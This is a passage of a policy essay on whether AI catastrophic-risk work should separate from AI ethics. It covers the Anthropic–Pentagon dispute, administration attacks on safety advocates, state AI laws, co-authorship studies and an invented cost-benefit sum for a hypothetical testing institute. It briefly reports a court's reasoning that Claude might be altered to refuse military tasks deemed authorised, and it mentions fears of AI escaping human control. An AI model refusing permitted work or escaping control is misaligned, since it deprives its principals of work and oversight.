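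A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one, upholding the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

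The word "woke" played little part in the Washington ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the military considered authorised. That argument is about who controls a tool, and the government could have made it against a company that had never trained a model to avoid a slur.

### How far the dispute tests separation

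Anthropic's two limits involve both AI ethics and catastrophic risk. Surveillance is a traditional concern of AI ethics, while autonomous weapons are closer to catastrophic risk, particularly if a few people could use them to seize power. A company that cared only about pathogens and runaway systems might have signed the Pentagon's contract and avoided the dispute. Officials used the same word for these limits as for the ethnic mix of generated pictures, though the two are unrelated.

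Most popular chatbots have protections against slurs and hate speech, so if Anthropic had been punished for its work on content, OpenAI and Google should have been punished too. They had agreed to "any lawful" use and kept their contracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, even sided with Anthropic in public and suggested that most of the field had the same red lines. Anthropic differed because it had refused the contract term, and also because of its reputation. Valerie Wirtschafter, a guest on the Brookings podcast episode *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, thought the White House saw the company as more "risk minded" than its competitors and "Biden administration coded".

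Softening its policy on catastrophic risk did not help the company either. On the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic released a looser version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments as its models become more capable. Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, reports that the company cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. There is no sign that Anthropic meant the change as an offer to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's demands were not about this policy. But the episode shows that an administration can punish a company for a limit on military use while being indifferent to how strict it is about catastrophic risk.

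The dispute also reached the US centre, whose new director lost his job in April after officials noticed that he had worked at Anthropic.

### The attack on catastrophic-risk work itself

Some of the administration's attacks mainly targeted concerns about catastrophic risk from the start. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known one in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay describing AI systems as "something grown" that their makers don't fully understand. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

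Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, supported Sacks. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), Krishnan argued that effective altruists (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good) and the safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to sneak in laws for the whole country through California.

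In November, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, as Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small group of donors linked to effective altruism. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, responded that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

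The table sorts these charges by whether a cleaner separation from AI ethics would answer them.

| Charge | Would separation answer it? |
|---|---|
| The safety lobby is allied with the left | Partly |
| Anthropic brings in "woke AI" through Democratic states | In principle, but it didn't |
| Warnings of catastrophe are fear-mongering | No |
| Safety rules are regulatory capture | No |
| A few rich donors pay for the alarm | No, and it could make the charge more convincing |
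| Anthropic behaves as a "foe" of the administration | No, though saying less about Trump might |

People who favour separation have Krishnan's charge in mind, and he had some grounds for it, since unions and progressive groups had backed SB 53. If a group campaigned without them, Krishnan would have less evidence for his charge, but his word "traditionally" refers to the past, so the group's history would still count against it. His complaint about California would also still apply, because a group that wants a state law has to work with whoever governs a state willing to pass one.

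The second charge is more discouraging. After the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks wrote that the real issue was its "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states like California, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks linked the two subjects even though legislators had already separated them by leaving rules on bias out of the California law that Anthropic had just backed.

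Separating catastrophic-risk safety from AI ethics does not answer the charge of fear-mongering, because the warnings about catastrophe remain. If anything, an organisation that drops hiring software and deepfakes to concentrate on engineered plagues has a more frightening message than before. It can answer the charge only with evidence that the danger is real, such as the model that could break into software, which changed the White House's mind in 2026.

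The charge of regulatory capture is weak on the facts, and it is also unrelated to AI ethics. SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers, so they spare the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill, which is odd if it would have protected large companies from competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei's worries were sincere and that the two sides disagree about the technology. Sacks thinks that AI is improving gradually in a healthy market and that the predictions of doom have failed. Clark thinks it is too early to tell, because AI may learn to improve itself.

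Separation could strengthen the charge about donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, and are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he is right, donors who fund work on extinction can't have created most of the distrust. But a movement that cut ties with everyone working on bias and jobs would look more like the small, wealthy circle that Sacks described. Support from parents and unions for the Californian and New York bills is better evidence of public concern than any statement from a foundation.

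Anthropic tried to calm the dispute. On 21 October 2025 Amodei published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims, in which he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that society should maximise the helpful uses of AI and minimise the harmful ones. He offered to work with "anyone of any political stripe", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as a foe.

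There is some truth to that. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which the "second cause" essay would call hobby politics. By the essay's standard, Anthropic's opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws was essential, because the ban would have blocked the rules it wanted. More restraint about Trump might have made the company less of a target, but that is different from separating catastrophic risk from AI ethics. Trump still called Anthropic woke four months after the conciliatory statement.

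### Colorado's law and California's

The administration's treatment of state laws is a better test than its insults, because the states had addressed the two subjects in separate laws. Colorado had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", a present harm within AI ethics, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic risk. If opponents respected the distinction, they would have attacked Colorado's law and left the other two alone.

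Opponents' first attempt to block state AI regulation, a ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, would have stopped laws on catastrophic risk as well as laws on ethics and content harms. It failed, and Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill.

A draft executive order that leaked in November attacked both laws by name, but for different reasons. The text, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, calls California's law "complex and burdensome" and says it rests on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It warns that Colorado's law might force developers to build DEI into their models and produce false results. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the draft blamed laws in both states on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had written something similar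 about Anthropic a month earlier, and the draft extended the charge to a law on discrimination.

Trump signed a revised order on 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complains that differing state laws are hard to comply with, that some states require "ideological bias" in models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. He cites Colorado's law as an example of required bias, and drops the earlier version's attack on California's law.

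| Federal move | Colorado (discrimination) | California (catastrophic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Leaked draft order, November 2025 | Named, as forcing DEI into models | Named, as "purely speculative" |
| Signed order, December 2025 | Named, as forcing false results | Not named |
| Legal means in the signed order | Exposed, with an extra argument against it | Exposed through its disclosure rules |

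The last row matters more than the change of wording. The order told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by March 2026. The law firm ZwillGen expected the targets to include transparency requirements, which make up most of SB 53, as well as bias testing and impact assessments. Just before the signing, Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Preemption Order to Threaten Boldest State Law Efforts* (2025) named both California's and Colorado's laws as prime targets.

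Colorado's law is open to an argument that California's is not. The order says that rules against discrimination make models alter "truthful outputs" and so require companies to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. ZwillGen notes that this reverses earlier Federal Trade Commission guidance, which warned companies that biased algorithms could expose them to legal action. The argument doesn't apply to a duty to publish a safety plan. If a catastrophic-risk law had also covered discrimination, federal lawyers would have had a second argument against it, so keeping the subjects in separate bills helped in this respect.

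Sacks's remarks that December are consistent with this. In a television interview reported in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he attacked Colorado for banning "disparate impact", where a system harms one protected group more than others even if nobody intended it. He said the ban would push developers to add a "DEI layer". But he also made an ordinary business complaint, that a developer can't foresee every use of its model and shouldn't be liable for all of them, and he objected to having 1,000 state bills on AI. That last objection applies to a catastrophic-risk bill even if the bill leaves out ethics and content harms.

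The record doesn't show why the passage on California disappeared. The drafters may have come to see catastrophic risk as a legitimate subject, or they may have thought Colorado made a better example for their voters. Republican governors had also objected to the leaked draft because it would override state laws, and DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism from both parties. New York's RAISE Act could not have appeared in either version, because Governor Hochul signed it eight days after Trump signed his order. She did so despite the threat of federal action, although she insisted on amendments.

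### Where the distinction helped

Sacks distinguished between the two subjects in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), an interview posted that November. He said the danger was closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*, and that the term "woke AI" almost trivialised it. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him describing "Orwellian AI" as AI that lies and "rewrites history in real time" for political ends.

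This offers advocates of separation some reassurance, because Sacks cared most about what models tell people, and a laboratory that only measures whether models can help make a virus was outside his main concern. But he ranked loss of control lower because he thought it was the wrong thing to fear. Work that is considered unimportant may be left alone, but that doesn't bring it money or laws. His choice of *1984* is also awkward in hindsight. The government in the novel watches its citizens constantly, and three months later officials called Anthropic woke over two limits, one of which was a ban on mass surveillance.

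Security testing received more active support, including Senator Budd's appeal on behalf of the US centre and the administration's new testing agreements. Supporters didn't have to approve of work on bias. Testing also places few demands on companies or the military, because the agreements are voluntary and the results aren't binding. Republicans who support measuring a danger may not support a rule that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, or a contract that stops the military from using one.

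Not all conservatives outside the administration accepted the wider meaning of "woke" either. After the California ruling, Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy claims about national security and attacking a business on social media (*Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons. A careful account of which risks an organisation works on may persuade people like these, even if it does not persuade Hegseth.

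Child safety fits the theory of separation worst. Much child-safety regulation concerns what chatbots say to young people, which is a content harm, and it would restrict the same companies that Sacks wanted to free from state rules. Yet Sacks called child safety a priority, and the December order exempts child-safety laws from its effort to override the states. It does not exempt SB 53. An organisation that dropped every content harm to please this administration would have given up a kind of AI regulation that the president had promised to leave alone.

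## Separating in part: options and a worked decision

Most research on AI safety and AI ethics is already separate, although nobody required the separation. An organisation considering separating them further can lose only the links it still has between the two fields.

### How separate the fields already are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 terms associated with safety or ethics, and used a language model to discard papers that contained the terms but were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% contained only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1%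 of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. They call the links between the fields fragile because 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide, since in any research network a few prolific people connect many of the others.

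The distances between researchers are better evidence of a gap, though not a large one. In the network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The share was slightly lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. Across their papers, 51% of researchers in the network had used terms from both fields, which is evidence against a complete split.

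The labels also don't match the split that advocates of separation want. In the instructions to the language model, the example of a safety paper is about making models less likely to generate harmful content, while "hate speech" is on the list of ethics terms. So the 83.1% doesn't measure contact between people who work on catastrophic risk and people who work on content harms.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, examines how much AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from an existing collection of safety papers and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how far the paper discusses the other field's positions) and integration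 (how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework). On both, 95.4% of papers scored below 3. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mentioned the other field at all, mostly in passing.

The scoring was difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check on the model.

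A low score is also weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but they measured only a lack of discussion. A paper on hidden triggers in neural networks, for example, has no reason to discuss warehouse workers.

For most research teams, formal separation would end few working relationships between the fields. The burden would fall on the few people who work across them, so an institute should find out whether it employs any of these people before deciding.

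### Sharing problems without merging communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers into four modes of engagement by whether each score is high or low. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

| Mode | Papers | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (both scores low) | 3,373 | Keeps people on concrete work; can shield funding from political disputes | Stereotypes of the other field go unchallenged |
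| Compartmentalised coexistence (only integration high) | 72 | Builds broad coalitions without settling old arguments | Problems that belong to both fields get missed |
| Critical bridging (both high) | 59 | Joint work on a defined problem, with disagreements left open | Can water down proposals where the two sides' goals really conflict |
| Radical confrontation (only engagement high) | 32 | Exposes whose evidence counts and why | Slides into personal attacks |

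An institute that quietly narrows its remit is choosing disengagement, usually for the reason given in the entry about funding. Public disavowal is a form of confrontation, which safety researchers rarely engage in in print. Only 0.34% of their papers were confrontational, compared with 1.48% of ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour a limited form of critical bridging, in which the fields share problems. They leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should ever merge. The two communities have different priorities and funders, and independent lines of inquiry are worth keeping. Attempts to bring the people together have had mixed results. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI runs a conference partly for that purpose. A researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said that safety groups still dominated the conference because they "have money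 and presence", and another said that the bridging "didn't quite work this year".

Two of the shared problems that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose would suit a testing institute. The first is working out what a test can prove, since researchers in both fields complain about benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to. The second is how safeguards interfere with one another. For instance, some methods for reducing toxic speech have made models more biased against marginalised groups, which a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

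They also suggest the security of models with public weights, the behaviour of many AI systems acting together, and public oversight of companies racing each other. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group discuss the safety of many systems acting together.

Existing bridging work is mostly about values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers is about robustness, meaning how well a model handles attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although a fifth of the disengaged papers are. An institute that only runs technical tests would therefore lose little by ignoring the current bridging literature. It might lose more as that literature develops, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have not shown that bridging produces better tests or safer models, and they say other modes may be better in some circumstances.

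### Partial arrangements and their faults

An organisation can take a distinct name and keep sharing classifiers, datasets and audit designs with people who study discrimination. This keeps most of the technical benefit but gives little protection, because anyone who objects to the work can still read about it in the organisation's publications. Sharing also tends to lapse unless it is somebody's job, because teams with different names and managers gradually stop telling each other about new tools.

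The institute can pair a narrower remit with a funded referral, in which it stops studying a harm and passes what it finds to a named body with money to act. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recommends something similar within government, with different teams or departments responsible for different concerns. The main weakness, as the British experience with bias shows, is that the receiving body can lose its money or disappear. A multi-year grant would help, though a later government could cancel it.

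Referrals also depend on testing, since an institute that runs no tests for discrimination will find nothing to refer. It would need to put a short set of screening questions to every model it examines and leave the full investigation to the other body. An opponent could then correctly say that the institute still works on bias. The institute has to decide whether it is willing to defend twenty screening questions in a hearing, because referrals won't work without them.

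A rule against disparaging the other field takes almost no effort to adopt and protects future alliances. It can also encourage people to support the other field publicly. Bristow and colleagues want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right, such as a safety researcher who criticises colleagues for dismissing present harms.

The rule could stifle fair criticism if managers apply it clumsily. Staff must be able to say that a particular bias test is badly designed, as they would about a test for weapons knowledge. The rule need only forbid them from telling the public that the whole subject is trivial or fraudulent. AI ethics researchers may not show the same restraint, since they write more of the confrontational papers. A hostile official may also want the very statement that the rule forbids, but the rule would at least help managers notice what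 they are being asked to give up.

Alliances on single bills let groups cooperate for a few months and then separate, as the supporters of the California bills did. Bristow and colleagues give other examples, including joint letters on nonconsensual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models.

How much a catastrophic-risk group must concede to win civil rights organisations' support depends on the breadth of the bill. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote to a commission of House Democrats asking that any comprehensive AI law require bias testing, impose liability for disparate impact and leave state laws in place. David Sacks attacked Colorado's law over disparate impact. A catastrophic-risk group that wants these organisations behind a comprehensive federal bill would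 have to accept terms that this administration has already rejected. A bill limited to weapons testing may not need their support, and it would put less pressure on the group to accept those terms.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Single-bill alliances rest on an idea from legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes can often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to a more specific one.

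Stix and Maas (2021) apply this to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They think it suits cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical decision can't wait. Whether AI could escape human control seems to be such a disagreement. Someone who fears that outcome and someone who thinks it absurd could both want limits on military AI, the first because of runaway weapons and the second because of civilian deaths.

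They offer a precedent from the Cold War. After early plans for global control of nuclear weapons failed, a group of technical and social scientists formed to oppose missile defences. The group kept to concrete goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This one case doesn't prove that unity caused the success, but the group did gain influence by agreeing on something specific.

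A more recent case is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that two groups of forecasters wrote together. Three had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very quickly. Their median dates for AI that matches top humans at nearly everything were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The other two, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

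Yet all five wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to check models during and after training. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. None of these proposals depends on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The essay is only a partial model for agreement between AI safety and AI ethics, because the five disagreed mainly about forecasts, not about whose suffering should come first. It is also easier to agree on proposals in an essay than on the text of a law.

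The Future of Life Institute tried the approach on a much larger scale in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it helped to organise. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the supporters. Meredith Whittaker also endorsed the declaration, though she had once dismissed existential risk as a ghost story. The preamble mentions national security, civil liberties and childhood in the same paragraph. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, had asked for more precise terms in 2024, and evidently saw no conflict between them and a broad alliance.

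Stix and Maas describe three weaknesses of such agreements, and the declaration is vulnerable to at least one: the parties can settle on principles too vague to require anything. In polling that Hardin cites, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but most AI executives would agree too. Other principles are more specific, such as labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in certain cases.

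Agreements of this kind can also break down easily because nobody has worked out their limits. Bannon and Whittaker may both want companies held responsible, then disagree over the first draft of a bill. The agreements are also stopgaps, and settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led the parties to a better one.

Stix and Maas suggested disinformation as a natural subject for cooperation, since a public that can't tell what is true is a problem for both fields. Four years later, a US administration closed an office for working on it, which they could hardly have foreseen. A measure that both safety and ethics researchers support can still be the one most likely to draw political attack.

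### A decision for an imagined institute

Suppose a public institute has a budget of $20 million a year and tests AI models for weapons knowledge, loss of control and discrimination. Its managers are considering whether to drop discrimination and leave the campaigns they share with civil-rights groups. They can estimate the result with a simple sum:

net gain = fall in the yearly chance of losing the budget × budget × years the protection lasts − costs

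All the numbers that follow are invented. The managers think there is a 15% chance each year of losing that year's budget, and that separation would reduce it to 10%, a fall of five percentage points. They expect these costs over four years:

- **Allies:** $1 million, to replace help that partners used to give free.
- **Trust:** $0.8 million, for outside reviews and extra recruitment.
- **Duplicated work:** $0.8 million, at $0.2 million a year, for data and software the institute used to share.

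The total is $2.6 million however long the protection lasts, because lost allies and shared software don't come back when opponents renew their attack.

| | Protection lasts one year | Protection lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of protection | 0.05 × $20m × 1 = $1.0m | 0.05 × $20m × 4 = $4.0m |
| Costs | $2.6m | $2.6m |
| Net gain | −$1.6m | +$1.4m |

On these numbers, the protection has to last 2.6 years to break even. An estimate of four years, the length of an American presidential term, is reasonable only if opponents keep to the truce and find no other grievance. One year may be closer to what has happened in practice. The US centre suffered its first serious loss about ten months after it first changed its name, although it kept its budget and the loss had other causes.

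The managers know their budget but are guessing at everything else. The next table starts from the four-year case and changes one guess at a time.

| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly chance | None | 10 points | −$2.6m to +$5.4m |
| Costs | $5.2m | $1.3m | −$1.2m to +$2.7m |
| Years of protection | 1 | 4 | −$1.6m to +$1.4m |

The answer depends most on how much the yearly chance falls, because that estimate has the widest range. If the chance doesn't fall at all, no length of time will help. This is a serious possibility, since officials have attacked catastrophic-risk work for reasons unrelated to bias.

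Suppose a third of the 15% risk, or five percentage points, comes from people who object to the work on discrimination. The managers' first estimate of a five-point fall then assumed that all of them would notice the change, believe it and stop. If only half did, the risk would fall by 2.5 points. Four years of protection would then be worth $2 million, and the institute would lose $0.6 million by separating.

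The sum understates the benefit of separation because it treats a lost budget as a single bad year, when a hostile government might close the institute for good. If closure is permanent, surviving the first year also preserves the chance of a second, third and fourth. With a 15% risk of closure in each later year, avoiding closure in the first year saves an expected 1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³, or about 3.19, years of budget. A five-point fall in risk that lasts only the first year is then worth 0.05 × 3.19 × $20 million, or $3.2 million, which puts separation $0.6 million ahead.

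If the five-point fall lasts all four years, the institute can expect 3.10 years of funding instead of 2.71. The difference is worth about $7.7 million, which leaves a net gain of $5.1 million. A fall of 2.5 points, the more cautious estimate, would still bring a net gain of about $1.2 million if it lasted as long. Managers who face closure therefore have a much stronger case than managers who face a cut, though the case still depends on the fall being real. Managers should be honest with themselves about which of the two they face.

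The calculation also omits harm to people whom the dropped tests would have protected. If nobody took over those tests, and they did $0.5 million more good each year than whatever replaced them, that would add $2 million to the costs over four years. For a temporary cut, the four-year gain of $1.4 million would become a loss of $0.6 million, which is the financial argument for a funded referral.

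### Taking one step at a time

The managers can adopt only part of the package, so they can work out the gain from each step separately, again assuming a temporary cut and four years of protection. Suppose that dropping discrimination from the remit achieves four of the five points and costs $1.2 million, for the duplicated work and half the loss of trust. Suppose also that leaving the shared campaigns achieves the last point and costs the remaining $1.4 million.

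| Step | Value over four years | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the remit | $3.2m | $1.2m | +$2.0m |
| Leave the shared campaigns | $0.8m | $1.4m | −$0.6m |

Here the institute should take the first step but not the second. Different guesses could change that. If opponents cared mainly about which groups the institute associates with, leaving the campaigns might reduce the risk by more than 1.75 points, which would be enough to justify leaving. The managers can test this guess before acting by reading opponents' past complaints.

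The downsides of separating matter less than how much it reduces risk, but the institute has more control over them. It can't make a politician respect the distinction, but it can pay for a referral, keep its allies on particular bills and avoid insulting anyone.

### Early signs that the choice is failing

The institute should write down what would count as failure before it announces the change, and set a date to check, perhaps six months later. Otherwise its managers will be tempted to explain away each disappointment. These signs would suggest that the protection isn't arriving:

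- **Opponents repeat the old charge.** The institute can count the letters, questions in hearings and requests for documents that mention discrimination, before and after the change. If the number barely moves, the fall in risk is probably close to zero.
- **They ask for something else.** The next demand may concern another subject, a member of staff's former employer or the wording of a result.
- **Supporters in government can't explain the difference.** If friendly legislators still describe the institute as working on bias, hostile ones are unlikely to have noticed the change.

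Other signs would show that the costs are higher than expected:

- **Referrals go unanswered,** or the body that receives them loses its funding.
- **Former partners decline a joint letter** on a measure they would once have supported.
- **The people who worked across both fields leave.** There may be only two or three of them, so one resignation is worth asking about.
- **Outsiders find a fault that the dropped tests would have caught,** in a model the institute had already examined.
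- **The institute's own spokespeople start to belittle the work it gave up.** They may do it because a narrow remit is easier to defend that way.

If the first group of signs appears, further concessions are unlikely to be worthwhile, because protection is the only benefit counted in the calculation. The institute may do better to take the subject back, which will be much easier if it has kept the old test questions and at least one person who knows how to use them.
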